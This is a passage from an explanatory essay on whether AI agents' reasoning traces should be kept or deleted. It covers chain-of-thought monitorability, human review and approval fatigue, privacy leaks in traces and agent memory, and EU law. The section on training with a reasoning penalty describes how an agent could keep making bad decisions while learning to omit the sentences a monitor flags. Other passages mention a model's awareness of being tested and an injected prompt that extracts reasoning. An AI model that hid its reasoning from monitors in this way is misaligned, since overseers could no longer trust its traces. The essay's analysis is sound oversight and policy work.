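OpenAI links the rise in controllability to Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning, and says it is "quite confident" that changes to the model's architecture did not cause it. Astra is reportedly a looped model, which passes text through some layers more than once and so does more computation per token written. According to the LessWrong essay, greater capability explains much of the decline, but the drop is too large for that alone. The essay cites a paper OpenAI published in March, which found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) made reasoning less controllable, whereas Astra's controllability rose during that training.

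The essay also notes that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning could count against the model. This is suggestive, but the essay concedes that it is compatible with a pure gain in capability. Outsiders lack the intermediate versions of the model they would need to settle the matter. The cause matters because OpenAI could reverse a training mistake but would have trouble preventing an effect of capability in every later model.

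In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take looping further, until nobody could read the models' reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

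OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well, but it does not specify the limit. It is investigating alternatives, including monitoring a model's activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview already includes analyses of activations, some of which attempt to measure the model's unstated awareness of being tested. If oversight moves in this direction, an archive of text will be less useful, and the accountant and her software company, who lack the model's weights, will depend even more on the provider.

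### Why training on traces can spoil them

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose a developer trains the accountant's agent to clear the inbox, and a grader scores each run. In one run the agent writes, "I'll mark this letter as routine so the inbox is empty". The developer wants to discourage this, so the grader also reads the reasoning and subtracts a penalty when it finds such a passage:

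$$R = T - \lambda m$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, $T$ is the score for the result, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $m$ is 1 if the grader objects to the reasoning and 0 otherwise. With $T = 10$ and $\lambda = 4$, the run earns 6. The agent could earn 10 either by dealing with the letter properly or by still marking it as routine and leaving out the sentence. Leaving out a sentence may be the smaller change to learn, so after enough training, the developer could have an agent that behaves as before but leaves cleaner traces.

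The safest course is to keep the reasoning away from the graders. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT [chain-of-thought] grading pressures" on Astra, meaning it believes that training did not substantially reward or penalise the reasoning itself. This statement covers only direct pressure. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, so training a model to give brief, confident answers could plausibly also make its reasoning briefer and more confident.

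The LessWrong essay mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, and suggests this may be why Claude models used to have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. It doesn't test that explanation.

Stored traces can create the same problem without a grader. Suppose the software company collects a year of traces, removes the ones its monitor flagged, and trains the next version of the agent on the rest. The new agent would learn from the good behaviour, but also from every bad decision whose wording got past the monitor. An archive that includes reviewers' comments could be worse, because it would also teach the agent what reviewers look for. The LessWrong essay raises a related concern about ordinary training data, which may now contain many public descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

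Overseers therefore have a reason besides privacy to bar stored traces from training. Training on them can teach the agent which sentences to avoid, even if the traces contain no names or private details, such as a client's arrears, and the user has consented. A consumer setting that permits both longer storage and training, like the one Anthropic offers for Claude Code, would have to exclude the reasoning from training to satisfy this rule.

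The rule has a drawback, since traces of real mistakes are useful for preventing new ones. Training a separate monitor on them is less risky because it does not reward the agent for writing differently. That protection ends if the developer later uses the monitor's verdicts to score the agent. People can also remove it by hand, for instance by adjusting the training until the traces stop looking alarming. OpenAI is studying training methods that would make models easier to monitor without giving them an incentive to obscure their reasoning. If those methods worked, the rule's drawback would be smaller.

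### Whether visible reasoning helps people find errors

Palod and colleagues tested this on 125 people who had finished secondary school, in five groups of 25. Each person saw eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry with an AI's answers, of which half were wrong. The problems were too hard for most participants to check by themselves, and they earned a bonus of 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The groups differed in what they saw:

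| Shown to participants | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the paper's figures, people who saw the full trace accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The trace did not help them catch errors, which is what an overseer would want it for. The abstract's conclusion that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct is stronger than these figures support.

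Arguments on both sides gave the best result for wrong answers. But each percentage for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance. The increase from 60.4% to 75.0% for correct answers is less likely to be due to chance.

In the same study, participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they did not find the trace helpful. The direction of cause is unclear, because participants rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who had just accepted an answer may have rated its reasoning more favorably.

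*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in reasoning and asked participants what they noticed. Where trust and agreement were higher, fewer errors were detected. Participants were poor at noticing omissions, perhaps because readers fill in missing steps themselves. This is a particular problem for summaries. If a summary leaves out that a deadline has moved, the accountant may well assume the date she already knows.

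#### The formats people prefer

Raw traces are tiring to read. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek R1's raw traces with summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and reasoning known to be correct. Participants rated the raw traces the least interpretable and the most demanding. An obvious remedy is to tidy the reasoning before people read it.

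In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested that remedy on 50 people. They had GPT-5 produce reasoning for the same problems in six formats, ranging from a bare answer to a plan followed by its execution. They kept only the 27 problems that the model solved correctly in every format, so that no format could look better just because its answers were right. Then they inserted one error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of 42 traces and asked participants to find it.

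Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a simple step-by-step trace. With the formats they preferred, they more often flagged correct reasoning as wrong, and they reported high trust and little willingness to check. A company that chooses a display by asking customers which they prefer could therefore end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

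The format of a trace may matter little when the answer is easy to check. In the *ReTrace* study, people judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with two kinds of diagram. The questions had clear answers that participants could verify directly. The accountant can do the same when she opens her calendar to see whether Friday is free. She is closer to the participants in Palod and colleagues' study when the agent has judged a legal letter from a country whose tax law she does not know.

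### Approval fatigue

The people in these experiments had agreed to spend time judging answers, whereas users delegate work to save time. On the earlier assumptions, the accountant's agent processes about 120,000 tokens a day, or roughly 90,000 words. At 250 words a minute, she would need six hours a day to read the full record. Checking a background agent's work nearly always takes more effort than relying on it, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Buçinca and colleagues which found that people may accept an AI's recommendation in that situation.

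Approval requests are much shorter, but frequent requests can teach a reviewer to approve without reading. If each of the six daily checks led to four requests, the accountant would answer about 720 a month. If one in a hundred were wrong, she would see around seven bad requests a month. Approving without reading would be the right choice 99% of the time, and each harmless request would reinforce the habit, so she would approve the bad ones too.

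Anthropic's warning about approval fatigue in Claude Duet describes the same process. In the statement quoted by Help Net Security, the company adds that it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks for approval, but it does not say how often users approve without reading. The warning is still notable because Anthropic's safety design relies partly on those approvals.

Duet requires the user's approval for every payment and new account, including in routines that run in the background. For some private information, such as health or financial details, her original instruction to send it can count as consent. This saves an approval request, but she consents before seeing the message. A separate automated check assesses whether each action matches her intent. Fatigue doesn't affect this check, but it can miss problems its designers overlooked.

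Adding the agent's reasoning to each request would probably not solve the problem. The accountant would have more to read 24 times a day, and the studies above suggest that the reasoning would increase her confidence more reliably than her ability to spot a mistake. A short reason against the proposed action, such as "this client has not used this address before", might be more useful. There is still little evidence for that format, though, and users could learn to ignore it too.

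### What the affected person would need

Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents and found that traces are more useful for debugging than for answering questions about a decision. Many of the documents describe tool histories, test logs and progress records, which developers use to reproduce failures and score an agent's work. Such a record may show that an agent sent a message but not the request that authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. It may contain the call that booked a flight but not the fare and cancellation terms the traveller should have seen before the purchase.

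Thirty of the documents clearly discuss effects on third parties. Only one clearly describes how to challenge an action, and it is about AI systems in general, not a working agent. One person did the main coding, and the researchers report no independent check, so a second reader might have classified some documents differently, but probably not enough of them to explain the gap between 30 and one.

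The client who wrote to the accountant about the earlier tax deadline later received a penalty. He has no account with the agent's maker and may not know that an agent read his letter. The full trace would be of limited use to him because he could not tell whether its reasoning was faithful. A plausible passage about tax offices sending many letters might convince him that the mistake was reasonable.

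He first needs notice that an agent handled his letter. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an affected person needs both this notice and an identifier that works outside the system to find the process for challenging the action. With a reference number, he could ask the accountant or her software company what happened to the letter on a given day. Someone there would need to be able to look up the record and give a reasoned reply, and have the authority to put things right, for example by asking the tax office to waive the penalty or by paying it.

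The trace would still be useful to the person who investigates the complaint. She could compare the reasoning with the letter, the action log and the accountant's instructions, and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. The client would receive her findings and the facts he needs to dispute them, under the same reference number.

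## What kept traces expose about people

The client who received a tax penalty is better off if somebody kept the trace. The same archive also contains other clients' debts, divorces and illnesses, and most of those clients will never have a complaint that it could help to settle. The argument for deleting traces starts from their position and has four premises:

1. A reasoning trace contains more private information than the agent's output.
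2. Some of that information concerns people who never agreed to the recording.
3. Outsiders can steal stored traces, and insiders can misuse them or find new purposes for them.
4. Nobody can undo the resulting harm.

The privacy argument can hold even if one of its premises is false, unlike the argument for keeping traces. For example, if a thief published the accountant's own secrets, she would take no comfort in having agreed to the recording.

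### Contextual integrity

A client's illness can be private even though his family, his doctor and perhaps his employer know about it. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a definition of privacy that suits such cases, called contextual integrity. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the proper flow of information within a social context. Each setting has norms about who may learn what, and information violates a person's privacy when it leaves the setting whose norms governed it. In the paper's example, an agent may give a user's medication history to a healthcare provider but not to a travel booking website.

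Suppose a client emails his accountant that he missed a filing date because he is having chemotherapy. He wants her to ask the tax office for more time. Her agent reads the email, reasons about it and stores what it learns.

| What happens | Who can learn of the illness | Does this fit his reason for writing? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a request for more time | The tax office, once the accountant sends it | Yes |
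| The agent reasons that he is in treatment until March and needs no reminders | The provider that runs the model | Arguably, since it helps the accountant serve him |
| The software company stores the trace to look for faults | Its engineers and its monitoring service | Doubtful |
| The agent remembers the illness and mentions it to a lender that asks about his income | The lender | No |

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes CIMemories, a benchmark that tests for the kind of mistake in the last row. It gives a model stored details about an invented person and a task, such as applying for a bank loan. Putting medical history in the loan application counts as a violation.

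Storing the trace for review is harder to judge. An engineer who read it to find out why the agent had failed to send the request would be serving the purpose for which the client wrote, but reading it out of curiosity or using it to advertise insurance would not serve that purpose. Storage therefore does not in itself violate contextual integrity. But the norms between an accountant and her client no longer automatically protect information about the illness once it is stored, so somebody has to write and enforce rules to replace them.

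### How much more the reasoning contains

Green and colleagues compared models' reasoning with their answers, testing 13 openly available models, including ordinary language models and models trained to reason, on two benchmarks. One benchmark uses 20 invented people with 26 details each, such as name, age and health conditions. The model is given a task, such as booking a restaurant table, and must decide whether to share a particular detail. The researchers instructed it to use placeholders for personal details in its reasoning.

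The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and even the most obedient model used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. The researchers classified a sample of the leaks and found that about three quarters were simple recollection. For example, a model asked whether to reveal a user's age first wrote down the age. The accountant's agent could likewise decide correctly not to mention the chemotherapy but still name it in its trace.

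Longer reasoning reduced improper disclosures in models' answers but made their traces more likely to contain private details. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers free of improper disclosures rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces with private details rose by 12.35 points. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the increased exposure in the stored traces.

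Models from 2025 are a poor guide to current leak rates, but the gap persists in newer tests. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models real conversations with private details marked, and told them not to repeat those details in their reasoning or their answers. The leak rates below come from the untrained versions.

| Model | Leak rate in reasoning | Leak rate in answers |
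|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 81% | 49% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 80% | 15% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 82% | 5% |
| Phi 4, 3.8 billion | 83% | 36% |
| Phi 4, 14 billion | 100% | 3% |

The larger models leaked much less personal information in their answers, but no less in their reasoning. If this pattern holds for the far larger models behind consumer agents, a user will learn very little from her agent's messages about what its stored reasoning contains. Outsiders can't easily check whether it holds, because the providers of those models withhold the raw reasoning.

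*Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two hosted ones, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, which were asked to write out their steps in the reply. The researchers put an invented detail, such as a phone number, in the prompt and asked for it back under a policy against repeating personal information. Across 11 kinds of detail, leakage rose from 52.3% with a plain question to 86.3% with a request for step-by-step reasoning. These figures count leaks in the steps and the final answer together. They probably overstate what happens when an agent sorts mail, because the prompts asked for the detail outright.

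The same experiment gives little evidence that keeping traces short makes them safe. In most of the models, leakage jumped as soon as any reasoning was allowed, then stayed roughly level. Only in o3 did leakage rise gradually, reaching 53% as the reasoning limit increased from 138 to 1,035 tokens.

Training can reduce the private content of traces. Puerto and colleagues trained models to follow instructions about the style and format of their reasoning, using no examples about privacy. The leak rate in the reasoning of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 82% to 14%, but its score on a mathematics test also fell, from 45% to 28%. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning because it could make the traces harder to monitor, and they consider it an open question how much training pressure can be applied before that happens. An agent that follows privacy instructions in its reasoning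 also has more controllable reasoning, which OpenAI considers undesirable in GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence is mixed. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents reveal sensitive conclusions that they can reach only by combining several sources. Four models with reasoning enabled revealed such a conclusion in 82.4% of their traces and 81.4% of their final responses. Deleting the traces would have done almost nothing for privacy there, because the final responses also revealed the private information. An overseer could add that the trace is then the best evidence of how the agent came to disclose it.

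### People who never agreed to the recording

Most of these experiments concern the user's own data, but *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) examined other people's. The model received invented records of three people, one of whom was logged in, and a rule against disclosing the other two people's data. The settings included a hospital portal, a company's personnel assistant and a tax office. In all four model families that could reason, some replies (3% to 49%, depending on the model) included protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer.

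The model Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 55% of its answers without reasoning and in 42% with it, but when the reasoning is also counted, it exposed data in 65% of replies. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model. Most of the test questions were requests for another person's data, so rates should be lower in ordinary use. But Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. The tax arrears of the accountant's second client similarly appeared in the reasoning about someone else's appointment.

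The accountant can agree to have her agent's traces kept, but her clients can't, because they don't know that an agent reads their letters. They also can't easily stop writing to their accountant. Their lack of consent doesn't by itself settle the matter, since they never agreed to her email provider or her filing cabinet either, and few people would say that she wronged them by using one. Contextual integrity offers a better test: whether the agent's record stays within the purpose for which the clients wrote. Unlike a filing cabinet, the agent also writes down guesses about the people whose letters it reads.

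An overseer can reply that third parties need the record too. Shi and DiFranzo mention a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger never agreed to the recording, but she would want somebody to be able to find out why she lost her seat. Third parties therefore differ in whether deletion serves them. The client with the penalty gains from a stored trace, while the client with cancer mostly bears its risks, unless the agent also makes a mistake in his case.

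### What agents reveal from memory

Agents with memory sometimes use stored information in tasks where it doesn't belong. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 cases to study this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. In one example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session she mentions her booking code, and later a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The sessions together reveal that she is in counselling, although no single session does.

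The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task that did not require this fact and told it not to volunteer private details. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three attempts stated the complete fact, including who, what, where and when. The agent disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases across six memory systems, in 22.9% when it received the full session history instead, and in none when it had no history. On this evidence, giving an agent its old transcripts is riskier than giving it selected notes.

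LangMem had the fewest disclosures of any system, largely because it often failed to give the model all the relevant facts. They all reached the model in only 60% of LangMem's runs, but in every run of A-Mem, the system with the most disclosures. When the model had all the facts, its answers revealed the complete secret at nearly the same rate, 13.8% with LangMem and 14.4% with A-Mem. A filter that checks each note as the agent saves it would not solve the problem, because a date or a code is harmless until it is combined with the other pieces of the secret.

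Leaks also accumulate with use. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that, after 48 tasks on the CIMemories benchmark, a small Qwen model had improperly disclosed about 26% of the stored attributes at least once. A version trained to respect context stayed below 5%, so agents with memory can leak much less. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated 300 user profiles over 80 sessions each and found that, for every model tested, agents with memory eventually leaked more than agents without it. Memory sometimes reduced leakage early on, and it improved the agents' work. In a pilot with eight people, who were told not to state any new attributes, the agent inferred more of them about every participant when memory was on, but the pilot was too small to estimate the size of the effect.

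These tests all depend on somebody's judgement about which disclosures are improper. CIMemories comes with a label for each combination of fact and task. Yang and colleagues had people settle the cases in their benchmark where AI models disagreed about the norms. Ahrend and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from revealing a fact varies with the law, the culture and the person. The client with cancer might be glad for a lender to know why his income fell, or he might object to any software reading his email, and the accountant can't learn which from a benchmark's label.

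Overseers can keep reasoning traces for review without letting agents read them. But if the archive also serves as the agents' memory, an agent may reveal personal information from old traces. In one of Otroshi Shahreza's tests, the context of Olmo 3 7B Think no longer contained another person's record but still contained the model's earlier reasoning about it. When the user asked a follow-up question, the model repeated part of the record from that reasoning in 8 of 57 conversations.

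### How separate facts become a profile

Qiao and colleagues illustrate aggregation with an employee who asks an agent to prepare his weekly expense report. His bank statement shows a restaurant charge, his calendar shows a lunch at the same time, and his contacts list identifies his companion as a recruiter at a competitor. His search history includes a search on whether non-compete clauses are valid. The agent concludes that he may be looking for another job and puts this in the report, which goes to his manager.

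Each service held only part of this information. The bank had no record of who was at the lunch, and the search was not in the calendar. An agent's record combines the parts in order under one person's name, so a reader can see that the search came after the lunch. The reasoning may also contain the conclusion itself, so the reader does not have to infer it. In the accountant's archive, a weekly gap in a client's calendar, a pharmacy bill and an apology for being tired could together reveal his cancer even if he had never mentioned it.

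In the experiment, six models revealed the sensitive conclusion in an average of 88.6% of 1,000 cases, while completing 98% of the tasks. But Qiao and colleagues built every case so that the facts needed for the task also pointed to that conclusion, and they say the results do not estimate how often agents do this in real use.

Deleting the reasoning and keeping the action log removes only part of the risk. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people and had agents carry out travel, health, shopping and career-learning tasks for each one. Four AI models then tried to infer 17 attributes of each person from the tool calls, without the conversation or the reasoning.

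| What the model could see | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 18% |
| Tool calls from one area of life | 26% |
| Tool calls from all four areas, linked | 33% |

The increase from 18% to 26% is modest, and linking the four areas adds nearly as much again. Most of the useful evidence came from the inputs and results of the tool calls. Adding the inputs to a record of tool names and their order raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, and adding the results raised it by 10. These gains support the cautious defaults of monitoring tools that record only which tool ran and when.

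#### When an inference is wrong

The figures from Duan and colleagues also mean that about three quarters of the guesses from a single area were wrong. The models had to guess every attribute, so an agent that speculated only when it had good reason would presumably do better. But wrong guesses also leave a lasting record. If an agent misreads the tired client's apology and writes "probably drinking again", that phrase becomes information about him. A later run may treat it as a fact, and he can't correct it because he has never seen it.

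Even a refusal can give rise to a false belief. In Otroshi Shahreza's experiment, Qwen3 32B, with reasoning switched on, declined to say whether a person had a mental health diagnosis for 75% of those who had a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. Suppose that one person in ten has such a diagnosis. The share of refusals that would concern someone with a diagnosis is then

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

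A reader of the log who took each refusal as a sign of mental illness would be wrong about three people in four.

One argument for keeping the reasoning here is that it may show the agent inferred "drinking again" from a single tired-sounding email. A note in the agent's memory would contain only the conclusion.

### Employees and their agents

When an employee uses an agent at work, her employer can often read a record of the session, for example through Anthropic's Compliance API or GitHub's session feed. The record includes much that her finished work doesn't, such as how often she asked for help, which questions she thought too basic to ask a colleague, and what time she stopped for the day.

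Suppose the accountant hires a junior bookkeeper, who asks the agent three times in a week how to treat a foreign invoice. An engineer might read those exchanges to improve the agent's explanations. But if the accountant reads them before deciding on the bookkeeper's pay, questions she asked in order to learn are being used to judge her. She can hardly refuse to have them kept, because using the agent is part of her job. If she expects to be judged, she may stop asking and make mistakes instead.

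Shi and DiFranzo cite a 2025 study by Chappidi and colleagues, which found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. Resistance can also weaken oversight, because a company knows less about what its agents do when people move their sensitive questions to private accounts.

But an employee can also need the record to defend herself. Agents at work can edit shared files or send messages in an employee's name. If the bookkeeper's agent sent a client the wrong figures, an action log under her account might make it look as if she had sent them herself. The trace could show that she asked for a draft and that the agent sent it anyway. It would help her only if she could obtain it. If the employer can search the archive and she can't, the employer has most of the advantage in a dispute.

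### Why removing names is not enough

Companies often pseudonymise logs by replacing names with codes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can still recover sensitive information from such data, citing, among other research, work by Lange and colleagues (2025) on identifying the users behind smartwatch health data. Qiao and colleagues trace the general method to Sweeney's 2002 work on linking datasets. Details such as age and postcode, which identify nobody on their own, can together identify a person when another dataset lists the same details next to a name.

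A reasoning trace is full of such details. Suppose the accountant has 150 clients and the archive calls one of them "Client 17". The traces mention that he runs a restaurant, lives in a certain village and is getting divorced. If one client in 10 runs a restaurant, one in 5 lives in the village and one in 15 is getting divorced, and these facts are independent, the expected number of clients who match by chance is

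$$150 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{15} = 0.2$$

Anyone who knows the village could probably name him. Using the same code for him throughout makes this easier, because it connects a March remark about the restaurant with a June remark about the divorce. But reviewers need that consistency to notice when an agent has confused two clients.

Duan and colleagues found that models could rarely recover highly specific identifiers directly from tool calls, getting only 35 right in 16,000 attempts. This is reassuring about a stranger who has only the log, but less so about a neighbour, former spouse or colleague who already has a name in mind and only needs to confirm it. Pseudonyms still prevent casual snooping and limit what an engineer learns by accident.

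### Theft, new uses and lasting harm

The experiments measure how much private information a trace contains, but provide much less evidence of how often anyone steals it. Green and colleagues tested one method of theft by inserting text that asked a model to repeat its own reasoning. In 24.7% of cases on average, the model revealed at least one private detail beyond those they could extract from its instructions. That attack works on reasoning still in the model's context. Someone who broke into a readable store of old traces would not need to trick a model.

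A shorter retention period limits what a thief finds in a break-in, though it does not make the break-in less likely. After a year without deletion, the accountant's archive would be about twelve times as large as under a 30-day rule, and it would include clients who had left months before.

Kept traces can be put to new uses without a security breach. A company can change its own terms, as Anthropic did when it lengthened its storage of feedback transcripts, and a court can order a company to hand over records that it kept for another reason. Because a promise about how traces will be used lasts only as long as the policy behind it, deleting them is a more reliable way to prevent new uses.

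A trace can add to the privacy risk even when the private facts in it already exist elsewhere. It is another copy, often at another company, and it may outlast the email about the chemotherapy if the accountant deletes that email. It also contains the agent's inferences, which were never in her mailbox. The strongest objection is that a thief could steal the email from her mailbox instead, which is a good reason not to count every fact in a trace as a new exposure.

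How long the harm lasts depends on what is exposed. Ahrend and colleagues put credit card numbers in their highest risk group, but a bank can replace a card within days, whereas a client's medical history can't be replaced. Money may compensate for a lost contract, but an employer who has learned of a cancer diagnosis will still know about it after the record is deleted. As Yang and colleagues point out, deleting a record after an agent has disclosed it does not make the recipient forget.

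Deleting a trace is just as irreversible, because no one can later recover the reasoning behind the misfiled tax letter. The software company has to set its retention period before it knows whether a theft of the traces or a client's complaint will come first.

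## Legal duties to keep traces and to delete them

The law limits the software company's choice of that period. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act will require some companies to store the logs of their AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. Courts can also order a company to keep records it was about to delete. In the examples below, the accountant and her clients live in the EU, except where an example comes from a United States court.

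### Who has to keep logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text on their logs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The provider (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26(6)) must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Under the Act, the provider is the company that markets a system under its own name. For the accountant's agent, that is the software company, not OpenAI.

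The accountant's agent is probably not high-risk. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not sorting an accountant's mail. The agent would become high-risk if she had it rank applicants for the bookkeeper's job. Under Article 25, someone who changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so she could become responsible for logging herself. People who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

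None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that, because of the delay, the Act requires explanations and investigations for about sixteen months without requiring anyone to have kept the logs that would help with them. Since 2 August 2026, a person refused a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output has had a right to have the bank explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Providers also already have to investigate the causes of serious incidents.

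### Whether a reasoning trace counts as a log

Article 12 requires a system to record "events relevant for" three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It does not mention reasoning. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

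*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reports that the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems never use the words "agent" or "reasoning". Pustozerova and colleagues also find no required fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider could therefore log each tool call, keep no reasoning, and still reasonably argue that it had complied.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a more demanding reading. It says the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share a high-risk task, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to decide or check. It proposes also recording changes in authority, human checkpoints, repairs and who owned the final decision. Even this longer list is mostly facts about how the work was divided, and a company could record most of them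 without storing the model's reasoning.

The better legal argument for keeping reasoning comes from Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 but argues that it can still fail to support this oversight. Suppose a hiring agent ranks applicants lower for gaps in their employment, and most applicants with gaps are mothers. The log would contain the rankings, but if only the reasoning mentioned the gaps, the provider would struggle to claim that the reasoning was irrelevant to identifying a risk.

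A technical standard may eventually settle the question. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published a reference to that standard. A draft on logging was open for comment until August 2026, but drafts at that stage are not public. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the Commission's request only requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12, which still leaves open what the log must contain.

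*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. Article 12 requires only the first of these three features, so the description is more a forecast of the rules than an account of what companies must do now.

Because the duty to keep logs covers only those under a company's control, a deployer that receives only a summary of an agent's reasoning can't be required to provide the original. The Act does not address encrypted reasoning, which a customer can store but not read.

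### Longer periods in finance

Financial institutions keep their AI logs with the records that financial law already requires. The law often sets a fixed period for keeping these records. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, requires firms to keep their communications with clients about orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. If an investment firm's agent emails a client to recommend a bond, that email can fall under the rule. The reasoning behind the recommendation is not a communication with the client, but the firm might still need to keep it, because it must have enough records for a supervisor to check that it followed the rules, including those on suitable advice.

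The accountant has a similar duty on a smaller scale. The EU's anti-money-laundering rules cover external accountants and tax advisers, who must verify their clients' identities and keep the evidence for five years after the business relationship ends. They must then delete the personal data, unless national law provides otherwise. If her agent checked a new client's passport and also read his remarks about his divorce, only the record of the passport check belongs with the evidence she keeps.

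### What the GDPR requires companies to delete

The GDPR applies to information about any identifiable person, including opinions. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By the same logic, an agent's note that a client is "probably drinking again" is the client's personal data even if it is false, and he can demand a correction if he learns of the note.

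Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit what personal data an organisation may store. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows it to process only the data those purposes require, and storage limitation allows it to keep data in identifiable form only as long as they require it. The GDPR sets no number of days, so a 30-day period is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. But if the software company's engineers never open a trace after day 14, the company will struggle to explain why it needs the other 16 days.

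Health information, such as the client's chemotherapy, needs an additional justification from a short list that includes explicit consent and legal claims. The client's email shows that he wanted the accountant to use the information to ask for more time. The email is a much weaker basis for storing reasoning about his treatment for a year.

Purpose limitation also restricts employers. Recital 71 of the AI Act, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), links record-keeping to tracing how a system works, verifying compliance and monitoring its operation. It does not mention assessing workers' performance, so the accountant could not use the logging rules to justify reading the bookkeeper's questions to the agent for that purpose. Employers must also tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's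 *Article 26*.

#### Guidance on agents

Regulators have begun to apply these principles to agents. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a very similar law, warned in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations may define their purposes too broadly in order to cover open-ended tasks. This problem is inherent in agentic AI, which the European Data Protection Supervisor, the body that oversees the EU's own institutions, describes as systems that fulfil "goals rather than isolated tasks" (quoted by Pustozerova and colleagues). The instruction "find a free morning for this client" justifies reading one week of the calendar, but "keep my practice running smoothly" could justify reading almost anything.

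Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI lists traceability and auditability as requirements, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). This is compatible with the British warning, since an organisation can keep a record of an agent's actions for a stated purpose and delete it after three months, for example.

#### Access and erasure

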